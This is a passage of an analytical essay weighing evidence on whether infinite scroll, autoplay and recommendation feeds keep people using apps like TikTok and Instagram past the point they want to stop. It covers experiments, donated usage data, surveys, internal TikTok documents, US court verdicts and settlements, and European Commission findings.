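This suggests that brief interruptions in a feed do little to make people leave. But an advert is a poor substitute for a page end, because a user can scroll past it without deciding anything. Hiding adverts also makes the feed more pleasant, so even the 6% might have nothing to do with interruptions.

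Some adverts may also help to keep people on Facebook. In another part of the experiment, the extension replaced each user's adverts with ones that Facebook had chosen for other people. The number of interruptions stayed the same, but over 19 weeks these users spent 13% less time on Facebook than their control group. An interruption's content seems to matter at least as much as the interruption itself, which fits the odd results for Kim and colleagues' black screens and names.

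### Why friction works on people with no trouble stopping

A drop in use after someone adds friction to an app doesn't show that people had been overusing it, though people often infer this. Friction makes the app harder to use, and people do most things less when doing them takes more effort.

Suppose the restorer's first video of the evening is worth 10 to her, compared with whatever else she could be doing, and each later one is worth 2 less than the one before. If she has no self-control problem, she stops after the fifth, because the sixth is worth nothing. If temptation makes every video seem worth 5 more than it is, she watches eight. The table shows what happens if she has to tap before every video, which takes 3 off the value of each, and what happens if the app instead pauses once, after the fifth video, which takes 3 off her total but removes the temptation.

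| | No friction | Tap before every video | One pause after the fifth video |
|---|---|---|---|
| No self-control problem | 5 videos, gain of 30 | 4 videos, gain of 16 | 5 videos, gain of 30 |
| Tempted | 8 videos, gain of 24 | 6 videos, gain of 12 | 5 videos, gain of 27 |

The taps reduce her viewing and leave her worse off whether or not she is tempted. A researcher couldn't tell from the number of videos alone which was the case. The single pause helps her if she is tempted and otherwise has no effect on her, because she has already left when it appears. In practice, nobody knows at which video she would want to stop, and a pause that comes too early interrupts her just as a tap does.

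These numbers are invented, but they match the complaints in the experiments. People resented having to act on every video or post and tolerated occasional page ends better. Bao's simulated breaks and default limits had the same advantage of leaving most viewing uninterrupted.

### What the experiments could measure

Few experiments that add stopping points both let people stop when they like and compare them with people who have no added stopping point. An experiment needs to do both to show that a stopping point shortens use.

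| Change to the interface | People | Length | Free to stop? | Group without the change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No autoplay on Netflix | 76 | 10–17 days | Yes | Yes |
| Click-to-play or "load more" on TikTok | 20 | One visit | No | Yes |
| Pop-up, spots or vibrations | 104 | 7 days | Yes | No |
| Five-second pauses in YouTube Shorts | 84 | Up to 30 minutes | Yes | No |
| Compulsory reactions | 30 | One sitting | No | Yes |

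Only the Netflix experiment meets both conditions, and it had no endless feed. The argument that infinite scroll lengthens sessions therefore relies mostly on an analogy with autoplay and on the rapid response to pop-ups. Meinhardt and colleagues mention an earlier test of a tool that disabled several attention-capturing designs, including infinite scroll, and reduced distraction by 21%. Because the tool disabled several designs at once, the test can't show how much of the reduction came from removing infinite scroll.

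None of the experiments lasted long enough to show whether the effects fade, but there are good reasons to expect that they would. Dismissing a pop-up can become as automatic as scrolling, much as the partitions in Cheema and Soman's experiments lost their effect once people were used to them. Meinhardt and colleagues' pop-up resembled the reminders that apps already show, so participants may have had some practice at ignoring it, while the spots and vibrations were still new. A recommender retrained on a feed with a page end after every twentieth video might also learn to put an especially engaging video just before the break.

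Effects can also grow over time. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a review of industry experiments, reports that when the music service Pandora changed its number of adverts, the effects after a year could be more than double those after two months. A habit formed over years may take more than a fortnight to weaken. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) makes a similar point using the language app Duolingo. People who stopped using it for a few weeks would lose little of the language, even if the app had taught them a lot.

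### A decisive trial of infinite scroll

A platform could settle much of this by randomly assigning users to three versions of the same app. One group would keep the ordinary feed. Another would reach a page end after every twenty videos and have to tap to load more. The third would have a loading delay of a few seconds at the same points, matched to roughly how long the page-end group took to decide. Comparing the groups would show how much of any drop in use came from the delay and how much from having to decide.

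The trial would need to be large. For a standard comparison of two averages, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of people required is roughly

People per group = 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

If the standard deviation of daily use between people equals the average, detecting a 2% change takes 16 × 50² = 40,000 people per group. With 38 per group, as in the Netflix experiment, the same comparison could reliably detect only a change of about 65%. Schaffner and colleagues could detect smaller changes than this because they compared people with their own past viewing. Netflix and Kuaishou routinely test their recommenders on far more than 40,000 people, so they have enough users to detect a 2% change.

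The trial should run for at least several months and include new users, who have not yet formed a habit of using the endless feed. Each group would need a recommender trained only on its own data. Otherwise, the recommender for the feed with page ends would be trained partly on data from people who never saw one. Giving half of each group a feed ordered by popularity would also show whether page ends matter more when the feed is personalised. Kleinberg and colleagues' model implies that page ends should matter more if personalisation makes videos more moreish, but not if it only makes them better.

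As with the experiments on duller feeds, the researchers would need to track use of the whole phone as well as minutes in the app, ask people about their plans and any regret the next morning, and finally let everyone choose between the page ends and the endless feed. If the slow-loading feed reduced use as much as the page ends did, and most people went back to infinite scroll without regretting their evenings, the friction had probably just been a nuisance. If the page ends reduced use much more than the delay did and also reduced regret, and users stayed with them when free to choose, infinite scroll had been keeping people past the point where they wanted to stop.

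## Usage records and surveys

Experiments on feeds usually last days or weeks, and participants often know they are in a study. Platforms' records cover months of ordinary use, and surveys can record how people feel about that use. But neither can show on its own what caused the use.

### TikTok use over several months

European data protection law entitles people to a copy of the data a platform holds about them, and some will share theirs with researchers. *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues, 2024) uses histories from 347 TikTok users, who each received $5 to $20 for them. The histories cover 9.2 million video views between July 2020 and February 2022, so they show how people used an earlier version of TikTok.

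The files recorded when each video started but not when the user left it. The researchers therefore counted the time until the next video as viewing time and treated any gap of more than 105 seconds as a break.

Participants spent an average of 29 minutes on TikTok on their first day in the data and about 50 minutes on their 120th active day. The number of videos rose from 107 a day to more than 200, but the share they watched to the end stayed at around 45%.

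People might have finished more of the videos if the recommender had kept getting better at matching their tastes. Zannettou and colleagues suggest that it may be too hard to predict which videos people will finish, or that TikTok may deliberately mix in videos people will skip, because unpredictable rewards keep them scrolling, as in gambling. They have no direct evidence that TikTok does this, and acknowledge that people may have become choosier. Participants did like a growing share of the videos, which is some evidence that the match improved.

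The rise in minutes may be overstated, because the researchers left out days on which a participant didn't open TikTok. Someone who went from 30 minutes every day to 50 minutes every other day would appear to be using it more, although her average weekly total would have fallen from 210 minutes to 175. The sample also included only people who were still using TikTok when they donated their data. Including people who had got bored and left would probably have made the rise smaller.

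The Washington Post published a newer and larger analysis in 2025. According to GIJN, a network for investigative journalists, it covered more than 1,100 users, 800 of them American, and over 15 million videos from April to September 2024. The newspaper grouped people by how much they used TikTok in the first week. Gallagher (2025), in *When TikTok Time Adds Up*, gives these figures for the American users:

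| | Light users at the start | Light users after five months | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per day | 32 minutes | 71 minutes | About 4 hours throughout |
| Times they opened the app per day | 4 | 8 | About 20 throughout |
| Time between swipes | 15.1 seconds | 12.9 seconds | 11.4 seconds, falling to 10.1 |

Light users' average session, estimated by dividing minutes by the number of openings, lasted roughly 8 minutes at the start and 9 at the end. Nearly all the growth therefore came from opening TikTok more often. This looks more like habit formation than growing difficulty in stopping, although the average could hide a few much longer sessions at night.

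Grouping people by a single week can create false trends. Someone who was on holiday that week would count as a light user and then seem to increase her use when she got home. The jump from 32 to 45 minutes within a week could partly reflect this. But this effect should also have reduced heavy users' time, which stayed about the same, so there was probably some real growth.

*Analyzing TikTok Usage* (Pasricha, 2025) describes a chart from the project in which occasional users had the steepest increases. Percentages exaggerate the difference between light and heavy users, since ten extra minutes would double the use of someone who watches for ten minutes but add only 4% for someone who watches for four hours. Even so, light users watched for 39 more minutes a day.

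The data came from readers, according to *TikTok's mental health 'rabbit hole'*, the project's entry for the Online Journalism Awards. People who answer a newspaper's request for their TikTok history may be unusually worried about how much they use the app, or unusually interested in it. In either case, their 39 minutes would not be a good estimate for TikTok users in general.

Neither project can show that the recommender caused the growth. People may also have used TikTok more because their friends joined or they had more free time. Experiments that remove personalisation at random provide much better evidence of the recommender's effect.

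### How much of the feed follows known interests

*TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) used the histories of 220 of the same 347 donors to estimate how often TikTok relied on what it had already learned about them. A recommender can exploit a user's known interests, for example by showing the restorer a bicycle video, or explore by showing something different, such as a pottery video, that might reveal a new interest.

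The researchers labelled each donor's first 1,000 videos by comparing them with earlier ones. A video counted as exploitation if it met any of seven conditions. For example, it might share a hashtag with one of the previous 50 videos that the donor had liked or watched to the end, or come from a creator who had appeared among those 50.

By this test, slightly over half of the videos exploited known interests. Some of the matches were coincidences, because many unrelated videos share popular hashtags. When the researchers shuffled videos between users, about 20% still matched. They concluded that TikTok exploited known interests in 30% to 50% of the videos. The lower figure allows for these coincidences.

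Subtracting the 20% from the total slightly underestimates the share of videos that exploited a known interest, because chance matches add to the total only among the other videos. If TikTok exploited known interests in 37.5% of videos, and a fifth of the remaining 62.5% matched by chance, the total would be 37.5% + 12.5% = 50%.

The remaining videos may still have been personalised. TikTok could show the restorer a video about metal lathes because people with similar histories had enjoyed it, but the test would count it as exploration if it shared no hashtag or creator with her earlier videos. The estimate therefore measures visible repetition of interests rather than everything the recommender had learned.

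Users with the most exploitation liked 14% of their videos, while those with the least liked 3%. Vombatkere and colleagues conclude that likes strongly influence personalisation. That may be right, but the comparison is partly circular because liking a video makes later videos more likely to count as exploitation.

### Defining addiction by watch time

Platform logs don't record whether people meant to stop, so researchers looking for addiction in them have to define it by behaviour. *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (Xu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) starts from an idea like Becker and Murphy's consumption capital, in which past use builds a stock that makes present use more appealing.

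They give each video a preference score by adding the predicted probability that the user will click on it to the fraction of it she watched. They then fit this equation to viewing sessions:

Preference score = aC − ½bC² + wCT

C is the logarithm of the time the user spent on the current video, so each extra second counts for less. T is the stock from earlier videos in the session. If *w* is positive, longer viewing goes with a higher score when the stock is larger. Xu and colleagues call this addiction and use *w* to measure its strength.

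Xu and colleagues found a positive *w* in data from 10,000 volunteers on a short-video platform and from 1,411 Kuaishou users. The score rose and then fell, peaking at 6.7 minutes for the volunteers and 4.9 minutes for the Kuaishou users. The researchers call the rise an "addiction phase" and the fall a "recovery phase", and liken the pattern to substance abuse.

The pattern fits ordinary enjoyment equally well. The restorer might become absorbed in a series of tutorials, tire of them and go to bed when she had planned. She would count as addicted if her scores followed the right curve, whether or not she had trouble stopping.

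*w* could be positive even if earlier viewing did not make later videos more appealing. Data on videos late in a session come only from people who stayed, and people stay longer when they like what they are watching. Combining long and short sessions could therefore produce a correlation between past viewing and high scores.

The stock is also a poor measure of time spent. The paper's formula multiplies the first video's contribution by 0.1, the second's by 0.01, the third's by 0.001 and so on. If the restorer watches every video for nine seconds, the stock is 0.1 after one video, 0.11 after two and 0.111 after three, and it never reaches 0.112. If the researchers calculated it this way, the stock would be almost the same after fifteen minutes as after one, so it would be of little use for studying how her enjoyment changes during a session.

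### A simulated feed with more variety

Xu and colleagues next trained a language model to predict how long people would watch each video, using their addiction equation as the reward. They reordered the videos in recorded sessions to give less popular categories more prominent places. They then used the model to predict how long people would have watched the reordered videos, and fitted the equation to those predictions.

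The peak moved from 6.7 minutes to about 2.3, and *w* became negative. The 2.3-minute figure comes from a simulator, since nobody watched the reordered feeds. The reward used to train the model also assumes the addiction equation is right, so the result isn't an independent test of that equation.

Kim and Lee's small student experiment is some evidence that variety shortens sessions. But an earlier peak could mean that people would be less tempted or would get bored sooner, and the simulator doesn't show which.

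Xu and colleagues first write that similar videos prolong engagement, and later that similarity is a main cause of fatigue. Both could be true at different points in a session. They add that platforms could use their simulator to keep adults coming back without burning them out, so a firm might apply the same model to increase use.

### What makes YouTube users feel less in control

*How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency* (Lukoff et al., 2021) surveyed 120 users, asking each for three things that made them feel more in control of their time on the app and three that made them feel less in control. The table lists some of the features they mentioned most.

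| Feature | Mentions | Share that said it reduced control |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 128 | 77% |
| Adverts | 55 | 98% |
| Search | 36 | 33% |
| Subscriptions | 35 | 0% |
| Autoplay | 32 | 87% |
| Play controls, such as pause | 24 | 12% |
| Notifications | 15 | 53% |

People generally felt more in control when they had asked for what they got. One said it felt strange for the app to act before being told to. Playlists also helped, partly because users could choose their videos in advance and stop at the end of the list, whereas recommendations continue endlessly.

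Comments were split almost evenly on whether relevant recommendations reduced users' sense of control. Some people liked having an app that knew their tastes, while others ended up watching documentary after documentary. In every comment on irrelevant recommendations, users said these reduced their sense of control, often because they had to scroll further to find what they wanted. Making a feed worse could therefore help some people stop and leave others feeling less in control.

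The counts show which features participants thought of, not how much time each one added. Participants had to name three things that reduced their control, even if nothing about YouTube bothered them much. They were also fairly heavy users, watching a median of 101 minutes a day, because the researchers had excluded anyone who watched less than three hours a week.

### Most people say the features make no difference

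A much larger survey found less concern. *Addictive Platform Features and Digital Addiction* (Harpenau, Taş and Wiewiorra, 2025), a working paper from the German research institute WIK, surveyed 3,252 people in Germany aged 16 and over. Each person answered questions about only one of social networks, video-sharing platforms or online shops. Those who had noticed a feature on the services they used said whether it made them use those services less, more or about the same.

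For most features, a majority of respondents reported no effect. The average for infinite scroll and autoplay together was 3.27 on a scale of 1 to 5, where 3 meant no change. Personalised content had the same average, and no other feature scored higher.

Responses varied widely around these averages, so a feature with little effect on average can still have a strong effect on some people. On social networks, 40% of those who had noticed infinite scroll said it increased their use, including 19% who chose the strongest answer. For personalised content, the figures were 41% and 15%. By contrast, 32% said temporary posts on video platforms reduced their use.

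But the answers are weak evidence of the features' effects. To answer accurately, the restorer would have to know how long she would have stayed if the feed had ended, and she has never seen it end. Even the time she actually spent is hard to recall, and people in experiments have both overestimated and underestimated their scrolling time. Many respondents hadn't noticed the features. Only 608 of the 1,049 people in the social network group said that a network they used had infinite scroll.

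Harpenau and colleagues accept that the answers may be biased towards no effect, because experiments often find that such features increase use. In the Netflix experiment, for instance, sessions became shorter without autoplay, although nearly all participants had felt in control beforehand. The two findings are compatible, since someone can watch for longer because of autoplay and be content with that.

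### Do the features cause addiction, or do struggling users notice them?

Harpenau and colleagues also gave respondents a version of the Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale, which has six questions about the past year. Of the social network users who said that the features, taken together, clearly increased their use, 25.3% scored as at risk of addiction, compared with 14.7% of the rest.

The features may have contributed to these people's problems, but people who struggle to stop also have more reason to notice infinite scroll and blame it. Loneliness could also lead someone to use social networks heavily, score high on the scale and be more easily drawn in by the features. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could follow new users from their first day to see which came first, but they would still need an experiment to rule out causes like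 loneliness.

About a quarter of respondents who scored as at risk saw no need to limit their use. They may have been unaware of a problem, or the scale may have wrongly classified them as at risk.

### How scoring changes the number of addicts

On the Bergen scale, people rate from 1 (very rarely) to 5 (very often) how often they think about a service, feel an urge to use it more and more, use it to forget personal problems, try and fail to cut down, become restless without it and use it so much that their work or studies suffer. Harpenau and colleagues use two thresholds, the lower of which is a total score of 19.

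Suppose the restorer runs a small cycling channel. She thinks about it constantly (5), always wants to do more with it (5), often uses it to forget her troubles (4) and is sometimes restless without it (3). She very rarely fails to cut down (1), and her work very rarely suffers (1). Her total of 19 puts her in the at-risk group, although she has almost no trouble stopping and comes to almost no harm. Heavy users will tend to look addicted partly because the scale counts enthusiasm as a symptom.

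The threshold also affects how many people are counted. In the social network group, 17.6% were at risk at a total score of 19, while 4.7% met the stricter threshold of 24, which Harpenau and colleagues use to identify a disorder. *Heterogeneity of Prevalence of Social Media Addiction Across Multiple Classification Schemes* compares several ways of scoring the same 573 British adults. The share classed as addicted ranged from 0.7% under the strictest rule to 15% under one of the loosest.

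### People who call themselves addicted

People's descriptions of their own use can differ widely from their scores for symptoms of addiction. Nature Asia's *Psychology* (2025), a press release, describes research by Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood on 380 American Instagram users. Of the users, 18% at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted to Instagram, but only 2% had symptoms suggesting a risk of addiction. Anderson and Wood conclude that many people overestimate their addiction and that habit explains most excessive use.

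Anderson adds in Caltech Magazine's *#SoCaltech* that the true rate of addiction is probably even lower, because a professional would be unlikely to diagnose everyone in the at-risk group.

However, some of the 18% may not have meant addiction in the clinical sense, since people often use the word loosely. Only 5% substantially agreed that they were addicted to Instagram, which is much closer to the 2%. The size of the overestimate also depends on where researchers set the threshold for risk.

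The low rate is not evidence against the overuse claim, since people can regularly exceed their plans without being clinically addicted.

Anderson and Wood also searched three years of American news coverage and found 4,383 articles that mentioned "social media addiction" and 50 that mentioned "social media habit". They then asked people in a second sample of 824 Instagram users to think of their use as an addiction. Those who did so felt less in control and blamed both themselves and Instagram more.

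A questionnaire that begins with questions about addiction might lower respondents' sense of control before measuring it. Researchers could check this by asking a randomly chosen half of respondents about control first.

### Asking about regret after each session

Surveys are more informative about stopping when researchers ask soon after use and compare the answers with what people did. Harpenau and colleagues describe a diary study by Chaudhary and colleagues (2022) that covered 228 viewing sessions on four streaming services. Viewers at first actively welcomed the videos that autoplay suggested, but later let them play passively. After a run of autoplay, some were satisfied with what they had watched but regretted how long they had spent watching.

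Cho and colleagues (2021) used usage logs to study when people regretted using social media. Feeds of posts from accounts they followed encouraged habitual checking, which people regretted when they kept checking and found nothing new. Recommendations drew them away from what they had come to do and led them to stay longer. A page that ends might help with these longer visits but would do little for someone who keeps reopening the app.

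Researchers could extend this method to donated TikTok histories by asking people about their plans before some sessions and about any regret the next morning. The questions might make people more careful, so a randomly chosen group should donate their histories without answering any. With both plans and records, researchers could tell whether the light users whose use rose from 32 to 71 minutes a day had come to enjoy TikTok more or had found it harder to leave alone.

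## Company documents, court findings and regulators' findings

Platforms have far better data on users' ability to stop than outsiders can collect. They record every session and run experiments on millions of people, and some have studied compulsive use among their own users. They publish little of this, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from lawsuits and investigations.

### TikTok's test of its time limit

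Kentucky's attorney general sued TikTok in October 2024 over harm to young users. The state blacked out the passages of its complaint that quoted internal documents, but did it so badly that journalists at Kentucky Public Radio were able to read them.

One passage was about a tool that interrupts teenagers when they reach a daily limit, 60 minutes by default, and lets them continue if they enter a passcode. In TikTok's tests, teenagers' average use fell 1.4%, from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. According to the complaint, TikTok judged the tool by whether media coverage of it improved public trust, and a project manager wrote that the goal was not to reduce the time people spent on the app.

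If the standard deviation of daily use equals the average, a standard comparison would need about 84,000 teenagers in each group to reliably detect a change of 1.5 minutes. TikTok has enough users for that, so the 1.5-minute figure may well be accurate.

The figure is harder to interpret. Many teenagers may have wanted to stop and found the passcode too weak an obstacle. But those who were happy to keep watching would also have entered the passcode, however much self-control they had. To distinguish the two groups, TikTok would have had to ask teenagers whether they wanted to stop. The small average change could also reflect a large effect on a few people. If one teenager in 40 cut an hour a day and the rest changed nothing, average use would fall by 1.5 minutes.

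The limits that Allcott and colleagues tested reduced adults' use by 16%, but they chose their own limits in advance, and many couldn't override a limit immediately. The pop-up in Meinhardt and colleagues' experiment was as easy to dismiss as TikTok's prompt, yet the median time to stop scrolling was seven seconds. Both results could be right if people put the phone down when prompted and pick it up again ten minutes later.

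### From 260 videos to an addiction

In its complaint, Kentucky also turned a TikTok figure about habit into a stronger claim about addiction. TikTok had worked out that people form a habit of using the app after about 260 videos. The state pointed out that a video can be as short as eight seconds, so watching 260 could take less than 35 minutes, and concluded that an average user is likely to become addicted in that time.

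But the average user doesn't watch only the shortest videos. The people who donated their histories to Zannettou and colleagues watched 107 videos in 29 minutes on their first day in the data. At that rate, 260 videos would take about 70 minutes. A habit is also different from an addiction. The figure of 260 may also be weak evidence of how the videos affect people, because those who dislike TikTok leave before they have watched that many.

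TikTok's internal research also linked compulsive use to anxiety, poorer memory and lost sleep. This is a correlation, and people may turn to their phones because they are anxious and sleep badly.

TikTok objected that the complaint used misleading quotations and took old documents out of context. Lawyers do have an incentive to quote selectively. If a firm with a harmless product has a million internal messages, and one in ten thousand contains an alarming remark about the product, the firm's opponents will find a hundred such remarks, enough for a complaint. Test results are harder to distort this way, but if a firm has run several tests of the same tool, its opponents will quote the one with the smallest effect and its press office will prefer the one with the largest.

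Internal documents are still good evidence of what a firm knew and wanted, because employees were writing for colleagues and had little reason to make their own product look worse. They can also reveal experiments unknown outside the firm. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) describes an internal review, obtained by Bloomberg, of changes TikTok had made to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. TikTok had withheld these changes from a control group of about 10% of its users, including a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide.

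No one can tell from a single death what the videos contributed to it. But if TikTok assigned people to the control group at random, comparing that group with everyone else would show how the changes affected a huge number of users, including whether their sessions got shorter.

### K.G.M. v. Meta

In early 2026, a Los Angeles jury heard the first case in a consolidated action with more than 1,600 plaintiffs. The plaintiff, whom the court identified as K.G.M., was 20. According to The Washington Times (2026), she testified that she began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She said that recommendations, beauty filters and push notifications had led to anxiety, depression, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts.

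Her lawyers concentrated on features such as infinite scroll and autoplay partly because they had to blame the design. An American law, Section 230, protects platforms from liability for what other people post, as the Associated Press explains in WGAU's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). The prominence of infinite scroll in the case is therefore not good evidence that it did more harm than the videos themselves.

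Anna Lembke, a Stanford psychiatrist who specialises in addiction, testified for K.G.M. that social media can be addictive. Meta's lawyers argued that K.G.M.'s troubles had other causes, including her home life. Both claims could be true, because a product can be addictive for some people without having caused a particular person's illness.

Even a perfect experiment would not show whether a design caused a particular teenager's depression. Suppose a design raises the share of teenagers with depression from 10% to 12% and prevents no cases. Of every twelve depressed teenagers who use it, ten would have been depressed anyway. Without further information, the chance that any one of the twelve is depressed because of the design is one in six. A jury needs details of that teenager's life to make a better estimate.

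The jurors deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days, according to Huamani and Ortutay (2026). The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) shows that they answered yes to all seven questions. They found that Meta was negligent in the design or operation of Instagram, knew or should have known of a danger to minors, and failed to give an adequate warning. They also found that both the negligence and the failure to warn were a "substantial factor" in causing harm to K.G.M. They gave the same answers about Google in the court's *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026).

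In California, a substantial factor is one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than trivial, but it need not be the only or main cause. Jurors must find it more likely than not that something was a substantial factor, and nine of the twelve are enough for a verdict.

The verdict form doesn't mention self-control or any specific design feature. A juror who thought that K.G.M. could have stopped whenever she liked, but that beauty filters had damaged her view of her body, could have given the same answers. So the verdict is evidence that a jury held the firms partly responsible for her illness, but we can't tell from it whether infinite scroll or autoplay made it harder for her to stop.

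Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports an award of $6 million, half of it punitive, with Meta responsible for 70%. Google's spokesperson told Good Morning America that the case "misunderstands YouTube", which he called a streaming platform, not a social media site. Meta said teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex" and can't be tied to any one app.

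The verdict isn't final. In June, the trial judge refused to overturn it or order a new trial. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and Google said YouTube would appeal too.

### A settlement with a two-hour limit

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in New Mexico found that Meta's platforms harm children's mental health and safety, and set a $375 million penalty. Meta said it would appeal against that verdict too. In a later trial involving Meta and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, the plaintiffs allege that features like endless scrolling kept them hooked, according to CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial over social media addiction*.

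Four American states took Meta to trial in August, but there was no verdict. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that within ten days Meta settled with 52 attorneys general for up to $17.1 billion, without admitting wrongdoing. *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (Keller, 2026) reports that TikTok reached a similar settlement with Alabama a month later, for $116.2 million plus another $183.8 million if enough other states join. A firm may settle because it fears losing more in court, so the size of these payments is poor evidence of how much harm the designs did.

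The terms of Meta's settlement include a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, a block on use from midnight to 6 a.m., a ban on push notifications in school hours and the option of a feed without personalisation, according to *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired* (Shahid, 2026). Only a parent can change the two-hour limit, so it is much stricter than the limit TikTok tested, which teenagers could override themselves.

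Meta could learn the effect of these restrictions by comparing how people use Instagram just before and just after their eighteenth birthdays. Little else changes on that day, so a sudden jump in use would probably be due to the restrictions ending. If use hardly rose, either the restrictions had little effect or they had changed people's habits in a way that lasted. The comparison would measure only the restrictions' combined effect, though, and it would miss teenagers who had given a false age or moved to another app.

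### The Commission on infinite scroll and "autopilot mode"

The European Commission has gone further than the American courts in blaming particular features for making it hard for people to stop. It enforces the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services pose to society and to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce those risks. In 2026 it issued three sets of preliminary findings on feeds.

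| | TikTok, February | Instagram and Facebook, July | TikTok, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations | The same features | Repeated recommendation of similar videos |
| Alleged weakness of existing tools | Time limits are easy to dismiss | Time limits are easy to dismiss, even those on by default for teenagers | Efforts to vary the feed do too little, and "not interested" may not change it enough |
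| Changes suggested | Disable infinite scroll "over time", add effective breaks, adapt the recommender | Disable autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective breaks, make the recommender less engagement-oriented | Rely more on stated preferences and stop using viewing time |

In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (February 2026), the European Commission writes that TikTok constantly "rewards" users with new content, which fuels the urge to keep scrolling and shifts the brain into "autopilot mode". It adds that, according to scientific research, this may lead to compulsive behaviour and reduce self-control. The Commission repeats the phrase about autopilot in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (July 2026).

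This is the mechanism claim, in much the same words Adam Alter uses. The Commission says it based its views on the companies' risk assessments, internal data and documents, their answers to its questions, a review of the research, and interviews with experts, including specialists in behavioural addiction. No academic study of feeds has had such a wide range of evidence. But neither release cites a specific study or gives the size of an effect, so readers can't judge how strongly the evidence supports the claim about self-control. Published experiments provide much better evidence that autoplay lengthens sessions than that infinite scroll does.

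The Commission also criticises TikTok for disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it. TikTok should have looked at both, but neither directly measures trouble stopping. A teenager may be on TikTok at 2 a.m. because she can't sleep. Opening the app 20 times a day suggests a habit of checking more than a missing stopping cue, because the person has also left it 20 times.

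The suggested changes differ in how much choice they leave the user. If Meta disabled infinite scroll by default, people could presumably turn it back on, and if they were still glad a month later, that would be some evidence that it suits them. The Commission's phrase for TikTok, "over time", could mean phasing the feature out gradually or switching it off once someone has scrolled for a while. Someone who opens the app for five minutes would eventually lose the feature under the first policy, but probably not under the second.

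TikTok told Gizmodo that the February findings were a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform" and that it would challenge them by every means available.

### Rabbit holes and viewing time

The November findings focus more on what people see than on how long they stay. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which the feed shows people more of whatever they interact with, including videos about sadness, isolation or body image. Martin reports that officials said they had analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and system design experts. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, because their concern was repetition.

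The officials also said that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that "not interested" stops working after a while. Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) quotes the Commission's explanation that the algorithm prioritises viewing time over people's requests to see less of something. This partly agrees with Kaplan and colleagues' audit, in which renewed watching sometimes outweighed "Not Interested", though the audit didn't test whether the button's effect wears off by itself.

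The Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time to choose videos. This would affect users' ability to stop as well as rabbit holes, because time that users later regret spending on a video would no longer raise its ranking. Sessions might not become much shorter, though, because TikTok could still rank videos by predicted likes and shares, and people like and share many of the videos that keep them up at night.

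TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users "direct and intuitive control", according to Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*.

*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) notes that TikTok accepts in its own risk report that recommenders may contribute to extended use. But TikTok gives a single rating to a broad category of risks that also includes social comparison and dangerous challenges, so it is unclear how serious it considers extended use to be. It rates the category as medium-high before its safety measures and medium after them. The lower rating draws on figures for videos that TikTok removed for breaking its rules, but removing those videos does not address extended viewing of permitted ones. TikTok also reports how many people adopted its opt-in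 tools, but not whether the tools worked.

### What the Commission has to prove

None of the three findings is final. The companies can examine the Commission's files and reply, and a board of national regulators also gives its view. If the Commission then confirms a breach, it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, and the company could contest the fine in the EU's courts. The German digital rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie writes in *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) that the November findings were the fifth preliminary set against TikTok and that they have had no far-reaching consequences so far. Dittmer, who supports the November case, blames slow enforcement and a lack of clear standards. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) is more critical and calls the legal basis of the July findings contestable.

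Even a final decision might establish little about self-control, because a platform can break the duty to assess a risk even if the risk turns out to be small. The duty to reduce risks is closer to a scientific question, because the Commission has to judge whether measures such as time limits are effective. Figures like those in Kentucky's complaint would give it a strong case that TikTok's time limit barely reduces use, but it would need other evidence that the teenagers wanted to use TikTok less.

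The Commission and the Los Angeles jury also had to decide on the evidence available rather than wait for a better experiment, as scientists can, because children were using the apps in the meantime. A regulator may reasonably restrict autoplay for minors even if the evidence is too weak to estimate how many minutes autoplay adds.

### Data that researchers could request

The Digital Services Act gives researchers a way to obtain better evidence. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator can request unpublished platform data to study risks in the EU and the measures meant to reduce them. Platforms can ask for changes to a request that would expose trade secrets. Access has already caused disputes. Bot Mutiny notes that the Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok in October 2025 over researchers' access to public data.

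The most useful request would probably be for every test a platform has run on autoplay, breaks and time limits over several years, including those that showed no effect. This would largely prevent litigants and platforms from selecting which results to show. For TikTok's time limit, researchers could check whether the 1.5 minutes came from a small change among many teenagers or a large change among a few, and whether people who stopped at the prompt came back later that night.

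Similar data from TikTok's 10% control group might show whether more varied recommendations shorten sessions. Kim and Lee could study this question in only 30 students.

The law doesn't let researchers order a platform to run a new experiment, and a platform's logs don't show when someone meant to go to bed. Researchers would still have to ask users, and get their permission to link the answers to the logs.
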